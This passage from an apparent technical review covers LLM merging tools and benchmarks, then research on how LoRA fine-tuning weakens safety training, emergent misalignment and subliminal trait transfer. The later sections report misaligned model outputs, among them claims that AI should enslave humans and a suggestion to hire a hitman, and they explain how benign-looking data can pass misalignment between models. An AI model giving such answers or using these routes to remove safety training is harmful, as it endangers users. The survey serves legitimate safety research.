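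PEFT's merging methods include joining the adapters (`cat`), a weighted sum (`linear`), TIES, DARE and pruning by size. Some also have an `svd` version. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the ordinary versions of DARE work on the adapters' separate matrices, while the `svd` versions work on their products. `dare_ties` and `dare_ties_svd` can therefore give different models from the same adapters and weights, and only `dare_ties` can introduce cross terms.

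Hugging Face's guide recommends starting with a weight of 1.0 for each adapter and says that higher values often work better. One of its examples uses TIES to combine adapters for following instructions, writing advertisements and writing database queries, with weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Ludwig, a training program controlled by settings files, calls the same PEFT function but first normalizes the weights, according to Ludwig's *Multi-Adapter PEFT*. Copying weights between PEFT and Ludwig may therefore change the strength of the resulting adapter.

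### FusionBench

Papers on merging often use different models and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this with *FusionBench*, a shared collection of 74 fine-tuned models, 26 tasks and 16 methods. The software has separate modules for methods, models and tasks, so a researcher can change one and keep the others fixed. Eight of the methods merge weights, three are ensembles, and five recombine or enlarge networks. Unlike mergekit, which is for language models, FusionBench also covers image models.

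On eight image tasks with the smaller CLIP model, plain averaging scored 66.5 per cent, TIES 72.2 and RegMean 80.5, compared with 90.3 for the separate fine-tuned models. RegMean uses data from the tasks, which may explain part of its lead. Task arithmetic scored 68.0, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues got 71.4 for it with the same tasks and size of model. The fine-tuning or the chosen scale can therefore account for a 3-point difference between papers, so it is better to compare methods on the same checkpoints.

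The suite also tests merged models on blurred, noisy and otherwise distorted images. The 2024 paper's tasks include image and standard language tests, but none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### Who publishes merged models?

Many merged models are on Hugging Face's Model Hub, where anyone can upload a checkpoint. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the records of 1.86 million models there and found merges "considerably more rare" than fine-tuned models, adapters and quantized copies. But *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that merged language models are often more popular than the models they came from. Both can be true, because a few merges can attract many users.

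A recent example is a group of reasoning models made by evolutionary merging. *Darwin Family* (2026) reports more than 96,000 downloads by 22 April 2026 and compares this with the adoption of open reasoning models from major laboratories. The comparison seems generous, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads on the Hub over about five years, even though it counted each user at most once a day per model. About two thirds of the Darwin downloads were of copies that other people had compressed or repackaged. These copies will not change if the developers correct a safety problem in their own files.

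Song and Zheng note that merges have also reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which compared open models on a set of standard tests. A high rank is weak evidence of ability if the test questions are public, because a model may have been trained on them. A merge can inherit this problem, called contamination, from a single source model without its maker knowing. Making many merges and publishing the one with the best score adds another bias, since that score may be partly due to contamination or chance. A test on new questions is more reliable, but it has to come after the developer has chosen the merge.

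Better-controlled comparisons are also less favourable to the newer methods. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit et al. (2026) merged varied and possibly conflicting checkpoints and found that only task arithmetic reliably improved performance.

Some developers use merging to build models for a particular purpose. *Arcee's MergeKit* lists BioMistral and Aloe for medicine, Llama-3-SEC for financial filings, and Prometheus 2 for grading other models' answers. These developers could choose source models that suited their purpose, which is easier than combining whatever the Hub offers.

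There is also some evidence that larger companies use mergekit. Arcee AI's *IBM Research Uses Arcee MergeKit in Granite 4.0 Model Development* describes how IBM's researchers used it to test merged checkpoints and select configurations for Granite 4.0, a family of models for businesses. This is a supplier's account of its customer, and testing merged checkpoints does not mean that every released Granite model is a merge. Arcee itself also uses mergekit, which Atkins describes as part of its wider system for training and deploying models.

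### What a merged model's records contain

Mergekit writes a draft model card, the page that describes a model on the Hugging Face Hub. The card for one small merged model lists the base model, the other source models and the method (DARE with TIES), and has the tags "mergekit" and "merge", which make the model easier to find. The card for *arcee-fusion-lumaid-12B* also includes the configuration. Another person with a complete configuration and the same source files can repeat most merges exactly, though for DARE they also need the random seed.

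The uploader can edit or replace this card, and it is only as informative as the names in the configuration. For example, the hosting company Featherless has a page for a 1.5-billion-parameter merge, *merge_lenfmt_MRL4096_ROLLOUT4_LR2e-6_w0.5_dare_ties*, that identifies the base model but lists the two source models only as folders on someone's computer. Readers can see that each had a weight and density of 0.5, but cannot download or test either one.

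Many models on the Hub have no usable record. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* found that fewer than 30 per cent name their parent model and more than half have no card. Laufer and colleagues, using a different snapshot of the Hub, found cards for 67 per cent. The difference in snapshots may not explain the whole gap. Laufer and colleagues also found that models with a recorded parent or child almost always have cards, so missing cards are concentrated among models whose origins are already hard to trace.

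These gaps also affect research. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record how popular models were derived, because the Hub's own data often omits this. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), which uses models' ancestry to predict their performance, sorted 143 models from the Qwen2.5-7B family into "fine-tuned", "merged" and "other". The "other" group contained both original models and models with missing records, so it could include some merges.

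No one can recover the source models from the merged weights alone. If two weights average 0.3, they could have been 0.2 and 0.4, or −1 and 1.6. Comparing the merge with known checkpoints may suggest where it came from, but it cannot reveal an unpublished source model's training data or safety tests.

A user with a complete list of source models still has to check each one, because each may have its own ancestors, licence and restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of recorded parent and child pairs had different licences, often with fewer restrictions on the child, which might breach the parent's terms. For safety, the user also has to find out whether each source model had safety training and whether later fine-tuning changed its behaviour, neither of which is shown in a draft card with names and settings.

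### Do the tools test for safety?

The main instructions for mergekit and PEFT do not include a safety test as part of merging. Mergekit produces weights and a draft model card. The only test prompts in the PEFT guide are for an essay, an advertisement and a database query, which check whether the merged model still works but not how it responds to harmful requests.

Mergekit's graphical interface makes it easy to publish a merge without testing it. The user uploads a configuration, enters an access token and names the new model. When the merge finishes, the program uploads the model to Hugging Face. Whoever downloads it may therefore be the first to test its harmful-response rate and benign compliance.

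## How much of each model's ability survives a merge?

A merged model usually does somewhat worse on each task than the model trained for that task alone. In one large test on open language models, merges of five specialist models kept between 83 and 90 per cent of the specialists' scores on average, depending on the merging method. Depending on how researchers calculate them, averages like these can hide the complete loss of one ability.

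### How researchers measure survival

The usual measure is the normalized score from the adapter experiments, averaged over $n$ tasks. With $m_i$ for the merged model's score on task $i$ and $s_i$ for the specialist's, it is

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{m_i}{s_i}.$$

If $R$ is 100 per cent, the merged model matches the specialists on average. For tasks that no source model was trained on, researchers divide by the base model's score instead, so 100 per cent means that the merged model matches the base model.

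The following numbers are invented. Two merges combine the same four specialists.

| Task | Specialist | Merge A | Merge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 51 | 60 |
| Code | 50 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Translation | 80 | 68 | 80 |
| Medical questions | 70 | 59.5 | 28 |
| Average share kept | | 85% | 85% |

Merge A loses 15 per cent of every score. Merge B keeps three abilities in full but loses almost all of the fourth, where its score is close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on questions with four options.

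Even the ratio for a single task can overstate how much ability survives. Cao and colleagues merged eight versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one of which they had trained to recognize duplicate questions. That specialist scored 88.0 per cent. The merged model scored 63.2 per cent with each of the five merging methods, or 72 per cent of the specialist's score. But about 63 per cent of the question pairs in this test are not duplicates, so a model that always answers "no" would get about the same score. The merged model had probably lost the ability to recognize duplicates entirely.

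A strong base model causes a similar problem. If the base scores 72 on a task, the specialist 80 and the merge 72, the merge keeps 90 per cent of the specialist's score but none of what the specialist learned. The share of the improvement that survives is

$$\frac{m_i-b_i}{s_i-b_i},$$

where $b_i$ is the base model's score. Few papers report this figure, although it is closer to what someone merging models wants to know.

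### The effects of size and base model in 2024

Early merging studies mostly used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested models with up to 64 billion in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), using PaLM-2, a Google model whose weights are not public. They fully fine-tuned specialist models for eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight at a time. They compared four merging methods, four model sizes and two kinds of base model, one only pretrained and one also instruction-tuned. They tried three random choices of specialists for each setting, for a total of 384 experiments.

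The table shows the share of the eight specialists' scores that remained after merging them all with task arithmetic. For comparison, it includes a single model trained on all the data together. All figures are percentages.

| Parameters | Merge, pretrained base | Joint training, pretrained base | Merge, instruction-tuned base | Joint training, instruction-tuned base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 39 | 87 | 86 | 96 |
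| 8 billion | 42 | 106 | 88 | 96 |
| 24 billion | 46 | 120 | 92 | 98 |
| 64 billion | 67 | 96 | 93 | 99 |

The base model made the largest difference. A 1-billion-parameter merge from the instruction-tuned base kept a larger share of the specialists' ability than a 64-billion-parameter merge from the pretrained base. Yadav and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning separates the effects of different weights, which makes the models easier to merge. A simpler explanation for part of the gap could be that an instruction-tuned base can already do many of these tasks to some extent, so a merge that stays close to it scores fairly well even if the specialists' changes are lost.

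Merging more models lowered the share of ability kept, especially for the pretrained base. At 1 billion parameters, going from two specialists to eight lowered the share from 66 to 39 per cent for the pretrained base and from 91 to 86 per cent for the instruction-tuned base. (The paper's text attributes these four figures to the 8-billion-parameter models, but its full results give them for 1 billion.) At 64 billion parameters, the share fell from 80 to 67 per cent for the pretrained base and from 100 to 93 per cent for the instruction-tuned base.

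The team also tested the merged models on four kinds of task that none of the specialists had trained on, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. With task arithmetic, merges of eight instruction-tuned models beat their base by 3 to 18 per cent. The paper claims that large merges can generalize better than joint training, but the evidence for this is narrow. With the instruction-tuned base, the merge did better only at 64 billion parameters, where it scored 109 per cent of the base's score and the jointly trained model scored 105. They tied at 118 per cent at 24 billion, and joint training did better at the two smaller sizes. With the pretrained base at 64 billion, the jointly trained model scored 172 per cent and the merge 135.

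### Newer tests on open models

PaLM-2 was closed, and many of the tasks were short classification exercises. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *MergeBench*, from open models. They used four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. From each of these eight bases they trained five specialists, one each for instruction following, mathematics, languages other than English, code and safety.

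The next table averages the results over all eight base models. "Other tests" are tasks outside the five areas, such as reading comprehension and translation, and their scores are relative to the base model. The last column shows how many combinations of settings the team tried for each merge.

| Method | Specialists' scores kept (%) | Other tests (%) | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-weighted averaging | 83.0 | 85.7 | 0 |
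| DARE | 83.1 | 87.1 | 30 |
| Plain average | 83.1 | 91.0 | 0 |
| TIES | 84.8 | 91.7 | 30 |
| RegMean | 86.9 | 87.8 | 5 |
| Task arithmetic | 87.2 | 88.3 | 10 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 87.6 | 89.8 | 35 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, no data | 89.1 | 89.8 | 5 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, with data | 89.7 | 87.8 | 0 |

Consensus task arithmetic keeps only the changes that appear to matter to at least two tasks. On the larger models, the data-free version of Localize-and-Stitch had to copy more than 10 per cent of the weights into the base to work well. The method's original paper suggests 5 to 10 per cent.

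The choice of base model again mattered more than the method. The averages for the best and worst methods differed by less than 7 points. With task arithmetic alone, the share of ability kept ranged from 70.3 per cent for the pretrained Gemma 2B to 104.6 per cent for the instruction-tuned Gemma 9B. Llama 3B kept 72.9 per cent with a pretrained base and 93.9 per cent with an instruction-tuned one.

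In He and colleagues' full results for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter pretrained models, only the two versions of Localize-and-Stitch recover over 90 per cent of the specialists' performance, averaged over the two models. Task arithmetic recovers 88 per cent. He and colleagues nonetheless write that merges of these models consistently recover over 90 per cent.

Merges of the larger pretrained models also lost more of the base's abilities. On the other tests, merges of Gemma 2B kept between 91 and nearly 100 per cent of the base's score, while merges of Gemma 9B kept 60 to 82 per cent. Size may not be the cause, because the team trained the larger specialists with a learning rate five times as high and added reinforcement learning for mathematics.

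MergeBench's specialists have clearly separate roles, but checkpoints found online often overlap or conflict. Hitit et al. therefore took twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen3. They merged random groups of two to twelve and ran the merged models on sixteen standard tests, including MMLU. Before merging, only a quarter of the checkpoints beat their own base model, and the average checkpoint scored 1.1 points below its base.

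With all twelve merged, the average change from the base model's accuracy was as follows.

| Method | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | +1.07 |
| Task arithmetic | +1.02 |
| TIES with subspace boosting | +0.36 |
| TIES | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −5.36 |

Subspace boosting strengthens the weaker directions of the merged update. Model Stock averages the models and then moves the result back towards the base model, moving it further when the models' updates point in different directions. TSV-Merge keeps each update's strongest directions and makes them perpendicular to those of the other updates.

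Iso-C, which did well on image adapters, came last here. Hitit et al. note that Iso-C and TSV-Merge moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, typically by 100 to over 300, compared with less than 50 for task arithmetic. This distance may explain part of the loss. Iso-C replaces the singular values of a summed update with their mean, which cannot increase the update's Frobenius norm. If its merges still ended up further away, task arithmetic must have started from a shorter update. This fits the paper's description of task arithmetic as effectively averaging the task vectors. TIES had the opposite problem, because its scale of only 0.1, chosen in a preliminary study, kept it close to the base.

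### Do elaborate methods beat task arithmetic?

On current open models, elaborate methods do not reliably beat task arithmetic. TIES, DARE and Fisher-weighted averaging all scored lower than task arithmetic on MergeBench's trained tasks, and TIES and DARE required trying three times as many settings. On the mixed public checkpoints, only task arithmetic and its boosted version gained about a point. Boosting was less reliable with small groups, and pairs merged with boosting scored 4.5 points below their base on average.

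Localize-and-Stitch is the main exception. The version that uses data beat task arithmetic on seven of MergeBench's eight bases, and its average across all eight was 2.5 points higher. Several of MergeBench's authors, including He, also developed Localize-and-Stitch, so an independent test would be more convincing. The version that uses data also needs about as much memory as full fine-tuning, which removes one of the usual reasons for merging.

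Differences between methods also shrink in very large models. When merging eight specialists built on an instruction-tuned PaLM-2 with 64 billion parameters, all four methods kept 93 per cent of the specialists' ability. At 24 billion parameters, the plain average kept 77 per cent and task arithmetic kept 92. He and colleagues recommend starting with a plain average, which needs no tuning, and trying task arithmetic or Localize-and-Stitch if validation data are available.

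### What predicts a loss?

Longer fine-tuning makes specialist models more accurate but their merges less accurate. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared specialists after 256 and 2,048 training steps. On language tasks, longer training raised the specialists' average accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent but lowered the merged models' accuracy by at least 2.4 points with every method. On image tasks, the specialists gained 1.6 points, while merges by task arithmetic, TIES and DARE lost about 3. For T5 models from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, merging worked best after an intermediate number of steps. When training specialists to merge, it can therefore help to save several checkpoints and compare their merges, because the checkpoint that scores best on its own task may not produce the best merge.

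A merge can lose ability when task vectors differ in size or contain changes with opposite signs. If one vector is ten times as long as another, it dominates their sum, and a scale low enough for the long one leaves little of the short one. Changes with opposite signs can cancel each other. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and measured differences in size, the share of weights with opposite signs, the size of the conflicting changes and the angle between the task vectors. None of the four correlated significantly with the loss of ability under any of five merging methods. With only 28 pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the p-value for size differences under plain averaging was 0.098. The result does not rule out these causes, but it suggests that counting sign conflicts is a poor way to choose models to merge.

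Differences in the models' internal representations were a better predictor of the loss. The team ran five examples from each of the eight tasks through every model and compared the outputs of the last layer. Models with less similar outputs lost more when merged, and the correlation was significant for every method except DARE. The task also mattered far more than the method. Cao and colleagues merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters. In about two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 per cent of its score, and only one group kept every task within 10 per cent of its original score.

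They then used their measure to replace the worst task in one group, on which TIES had lost 70.8 per cent of the score. With two different replacements, the group's worst loss fell to 17.8 and 19.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the measure than it appears, because the other seven tasks had lost at most 16 per cent before the replacement. Removing the failed task would have had the same effect without any measure of similarity.

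**More source models** lowered performance in the PaLM-2 experiments but raised it in those of Hitit et al. and of Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. Wang's team made 10,866 merges of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using up to nine specialists in mathematics, science and code. They measured loss on unseen text and fitted the formula

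$$\mathbb E[L]=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b},$$

where $N$ is the model's size, $k$ is the number of specialists and $b$ is a small constant. Both $L_\infty$ and $A$ tend to fall as the model grows. If $b$ is close to zero, two specialists remove half of the second term and five remove 80 per cent, so most of the benefit comes early.

The formula follows from averaging. Suppose the task vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The average of $k$ randomly chosen ones has the same mean, but its covariance is only $\Sigma/k$. To second order, the expected loss is then

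$$L(\theta_0)+g^\top\mu+\tfrac12\mu^\top H\mu+\frac{1}{2k}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the base model. Only the last term depends on $k$. Adding specialists averages out their individual peculiarities, but it cannot bring the loss below what the mean task vector achieves.

These results conflict with the PaLM-2 results mainly because the researchers measured different things. In their tests across subjects, Wang and colleagues scored every merge on all nine subjects, even if it contained only two specialists, so each additional specialist covered more of the test. Yadav and colleagues scored a merge only on the tasks of the specialists in it, so additional specialists could only dilute the existing ones. More source models therefore tend to make a merge broader and each specialist's contribution weaker.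 The formula describes an average over random groups, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular task will collapse.

### Can merging create new abilities?

Some merged models do better than any of their source models on a particular test. In the GSM-Hard experiments described earlier, a merge of a mathematics adapter and a code adapter solved problems that neither could solve alone. But those problems need both skills, and each adapter supplied one. The Japanese mathematics model from Sakana AI combined language and mathematical ability in a similar way.

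Broader claims have weaker support. Hitit et al. report that task arithmetic usually beats the best individual checkpoint for three of their four base models, but their own figures contradict their choice of "best" checkpoint. For Qwen3 4B, the checkpoint they treat as best scores 54.5, although three of the twelve checkpoints beat the base model's 55.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, merges of four or more checkpoints never beat even the checkpoint that the paper used. The results do show that merging several mediocre checkpoints can produce a model slightly better than their common base.

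A score above 100 per cent is not proof that merging created a new ability. Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with the base model on tasks outside the training data, so one of the specialists might have done just as well alone. MergeBench's 104.6 per cent for Gemma 9B is relative to the specialists, but fine-tuning an already capable chat model on a narrow dataset can produce a weak specialist that is easy to beat.

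A direct test of whether merging creates new skills would need a task on which the base model and every source model do no better than chance, chosen before anyone sees the merged model's score. It would also have to rule out differences in answer format, which can make an existing ability look absent. Without such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that merging combines existing skills.

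### Joint training and distillation

The most direct alternative to merging is to train one model on all the specialists' data. In the PaLM-2 experiments, this joint training almost always gave better results on the trained tasks, though with 64 billion parameters and instruction tuning the gap was only 6 points for eight specialists. Joint training was also generally stronger on the trained tasks in experiments by He and colleagues, particularly when the tasks did not conflict and the data were well balanced. Their merged models kept more of the base model's other abilities, which the researchers attribute to smaller changes in the weights. Merging can also do better when some tasks have much less data than others, because it is then hard to find a good mixture for joint training.

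Merging saves a lot of computation only if the specialists already exist. Wang and colleagues report that it approaches the quality of joint training with negligible computing time, but that excludes the time spent training the specialists. If five teams each train on 100 million tokens, they process 500 million, the same as one joint run. He and colleagues likewise put the total training computation at about the same level for both approaches. Merging also requires computation for testing, since each of the 30 settings for TIES needs a new merged model and another evaluation.

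Merging is useful in practice because teams can work at different times, use different training methods and keep their data to themselves. When one specialist model improves, they can repeat the merge without retraining the others. He and colleagues cite Cohere's Command A as a released model that combines separately trained specialists. Llama 3's developers used averaging for a more modest purpose, to combine versions trained with different settings.

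Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of one or more others, the teachers. It doesn't need the teachers' original training data, and unlike ordinary merging, it works when the teachers have different bases or architectures. But someone has to collect suitable prompts, run the teachers on them and train the student. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as one pass through the network, so if the teachers are as large as the student and write all the text, distillation takes about a third more computation than joint training on the same number of tokens.

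Yadav et al. and He et al. compare merging with joint training but not with distillation, so their results don't show whether merging or distillation gives better quality for the same specialists. The two methods can also work together. Hitit et al. cite a 2025 project that merged models trained for different objectives and used the merged model as a teacher.

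## What does fine-tuning with LoRA do to a model's safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the training data contain nothing harmful, and LoRA does not prevent this. Although the base weights stay frozen, the adapter's update can change which requests the model refuses. Removing the adapter restores the original behaviour, but it also undoes the rest of the fine-tuning.

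Testing only whether a model refuses harmful requests can miss other damage. Some models trained on narrow, flawed data give harmful advice on other subjects, and some pick up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In several experiments, both effects were stronger with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning.

### Harmless data and refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary public datasets. They trained both models on Alpaca, which has about 50,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. They trained only Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, which has 80,000 pairs of images and instructions for teaching a language model to discuss pictures.

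The team then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of responses that got a 5, the most harmful score.

| Model | Dataset | Before fine-tuning | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
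| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the Llama model's count of such responses from 1 to 53. These Llama results come from full fine-tuning with the officially recommended settings. More passes through Alpaca did not make either model much worse, and both had lower rates after five passes than after one.

Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may simply forget its safety training, as it can forget other abilities. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training on thousands of examples in which the assistant always complies makes refusal less likely. They removed safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly to simulate a developer who takes no precautions, so the original datasets might do less damage.

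The size of the loss also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the Llama model trained on Alpaca had a harmful-response rate of only 5.2 per cent. That test searches for keywords instead of judging the content, and its requests are different. The loss also varied by subject, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories.

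Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately remove safety training with cheap fine-tuning. But the results on harmless data matter to many more developers, who may assume that a model they have adapted for customer service or teaching still refuses what it used to refuse. The rates are from 2023 and may be quite different for current models, whose safety training is different.

### Is LoRA safer than full fine-tuning?

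In the 2023 results, the Llama model's harmful-response rate after training on Alpaca was 25.2 per cent with LoRA, 24.8 per cent with prefix-tuning and 16.1 per cent with full fine-tuning. On these figures alone, LoRA appears to weaken safety training more than full fine-tuning does.

However, Qi and colleagues used batches of 16 examples for LoRA and 128 for full fine-tuning. When they repeated full fine-tuning with batches of 16, the rate was 23.6 per cent. The remaining gap between the two methods is about 5 of the 330 requests, which could easily be chance. With the same small batches, raising the learning rate for full fine-tuning from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased the rate to 46.4 per cent. Batch size and learning rate mattered far more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

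Qi and colleagues also did not match the two methods for performance on the intended task, because they used Alpaca as a stand-in for real tasks. As with forgetting in general, a method can look safer just because it has learned less.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared how the two methods change a model's activations. They first measured how the activations of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct differ on average from those of its pretrained version. This difference is a direction that roughly represents everything the model learned after pretraining. They then fine-tuned the Instruct model on programming examples and measured the cosine between the resulting change in activations and this direction. A value of −1 would mean that fine-tuning had moved the activations directly back towards those of the pretrained version.

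The cosine was between −0.75 and −0.80 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, whether the training code was secure or insecure. Full fine-tuning changed the model about twice as much in total, so it also moved it about twice as far back. That doesn't mean the model lost twice as much safety, because the direction includes ordinary instruction tuning as well as safety training, and the fully fine-tuned models almost never gave misaligned answers in the team's tests. The training examples also left out the usual chat markers, which may have pushed the model towards its pretrained behaviour.

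LoRA has a clearer advantage when developers use it to add safety training. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with reasoning models that scored well on mathematics and code but poorly on safety. Full fine-tuning made them much safer but lowered their reasoning scores. LoRA made them about as safe and mostly kept their reasoning ability, though some scores fell slightly, such as those of a 14-billion-parameter model on two coding tasks.

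If a low-rank update can teach a model to refuse, another may be able to undo that training. This would explain why limiting the rank gives so little protection in the Alpaca experiment, even though LoRA often preserves general ability better than full fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, researchers found that fine-tuning can also make a model respond badly to harmless requests. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe training OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The answers didn't mention the flaws.

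After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, but its behaviour also changed in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, about 50 per cent were. The team calls this broader change in behaviour emergent misalignment.

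Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The effect also did not appear when the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

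Most of the models trained on insecure code still refused explicitly harmful requests, so a developer who measured only the harmful-response rate could conclude that such a model was safe. The models also gave more misaligned answers when asked to respond in the format of a Python program. This happened even in some models that had seemed unaffected when asked the original questions.

Stopping training early to avoid emergent misalignment can leave the model worse at the task the developer wanted it to learn. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model, the models trained on secure and insecure code started to differ in their misalignment after about 40 steps. By then the model had begun to learn the coding task but was still improving. Emergent misalignment also appeared in the pretrained version of this model, which shows that it is more than a loss of safety training.

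### Emergent misalignment in small adapters

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made the effect easier to study by training open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that up to 40 per cent of these models' answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt note that Turner's team produced the effect with full fine-tuning in models of up to 14 billion parameters and with a low-rank adapter in a 32-billion-parameter model.

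Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the original insecure code. With rank-32 adapters, 3.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. The difference appeared in all four repetitions with different random seeds. Full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment when they tried several learning rates and up to three passes through the data.

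They also varied the adapter's rank. Because some models answered ordinary questions with code, the last column counts only coherent answers in prose.

| Rank | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Misaligned, coherent prose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to learn a separate solution for writing insecure code, so it strengthens the model's existing general tendency towards bad behaviour, which makes insecure code more likely. A higher-rank adapter can learn the narrow task without changing so much else.

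"Too little freedom" probably means that a rank-1 adapter is limited in the kind of change it can make, rather than in how much it can store. At 2 bits per parameter, even a rank-1 adapter for a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 1,000 bits for each of the 6,000 examples.

This restriction makes small adapters useful for research. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column, so the adapter can only move a layer's output along one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Researchers can then study what that direction represents and what happens when they remove it. With higher-rank updates, they first have to find the relevant direction among many others.

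Drake and Eberstadt looked for such a direction in the activations. They subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to another model, which shared only its pretraining with the first, made 2.8 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. In a model trained on openly harmful data, removing its own direction cut misalignment from 21 to 10 per cent. The direction therefore helps to cause misalignment, but about half of it remained after the direction was removed.

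The results do not show that full fine-tuning is generally safer. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, 22 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 1 per cent after training on good medical advice. The pattern with rank did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which gave misaligned answers at most about 2 per cent of the time at every rank when trained on insecure code. The comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning used the same data but did not control for how well each model had learned the coding task.

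### Subliminal learning and rank

Checking the training data for harmful content may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that have no meaningful connection to it. They asked a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining output then preferred owls too.

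Cloud and colleagues report that misalignment can pass between models in the same way as a preference for owls, through data that look completely benign. They found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model. When developers train on text generated by other models, removing every visibly harmful example might not remove the trait.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is mainly a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 3 4B on 10,000 examples per dataset. As they raised the LoRA rank, the effect usually grew and then shrank. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

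It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The team used this prompt while training rank-32 adapters on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When they tested the students with the same prompt, 50.4 per cent of answers named a wolf, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent.

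Nief and colleagues traced much of this effect to the word "Qwen". Applying the adapter only while the model processed that word reproduced most of the preference, and applying it everywhere else produced very little. A safety test can therefore miss a trait if it uses a different system prompt from the one in training.

The paper's title is broader than its evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues had found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's online interface. Nief and colleagues could not check whether that service uses LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how it trains models, and their conclusions apply only to the open models they tested.

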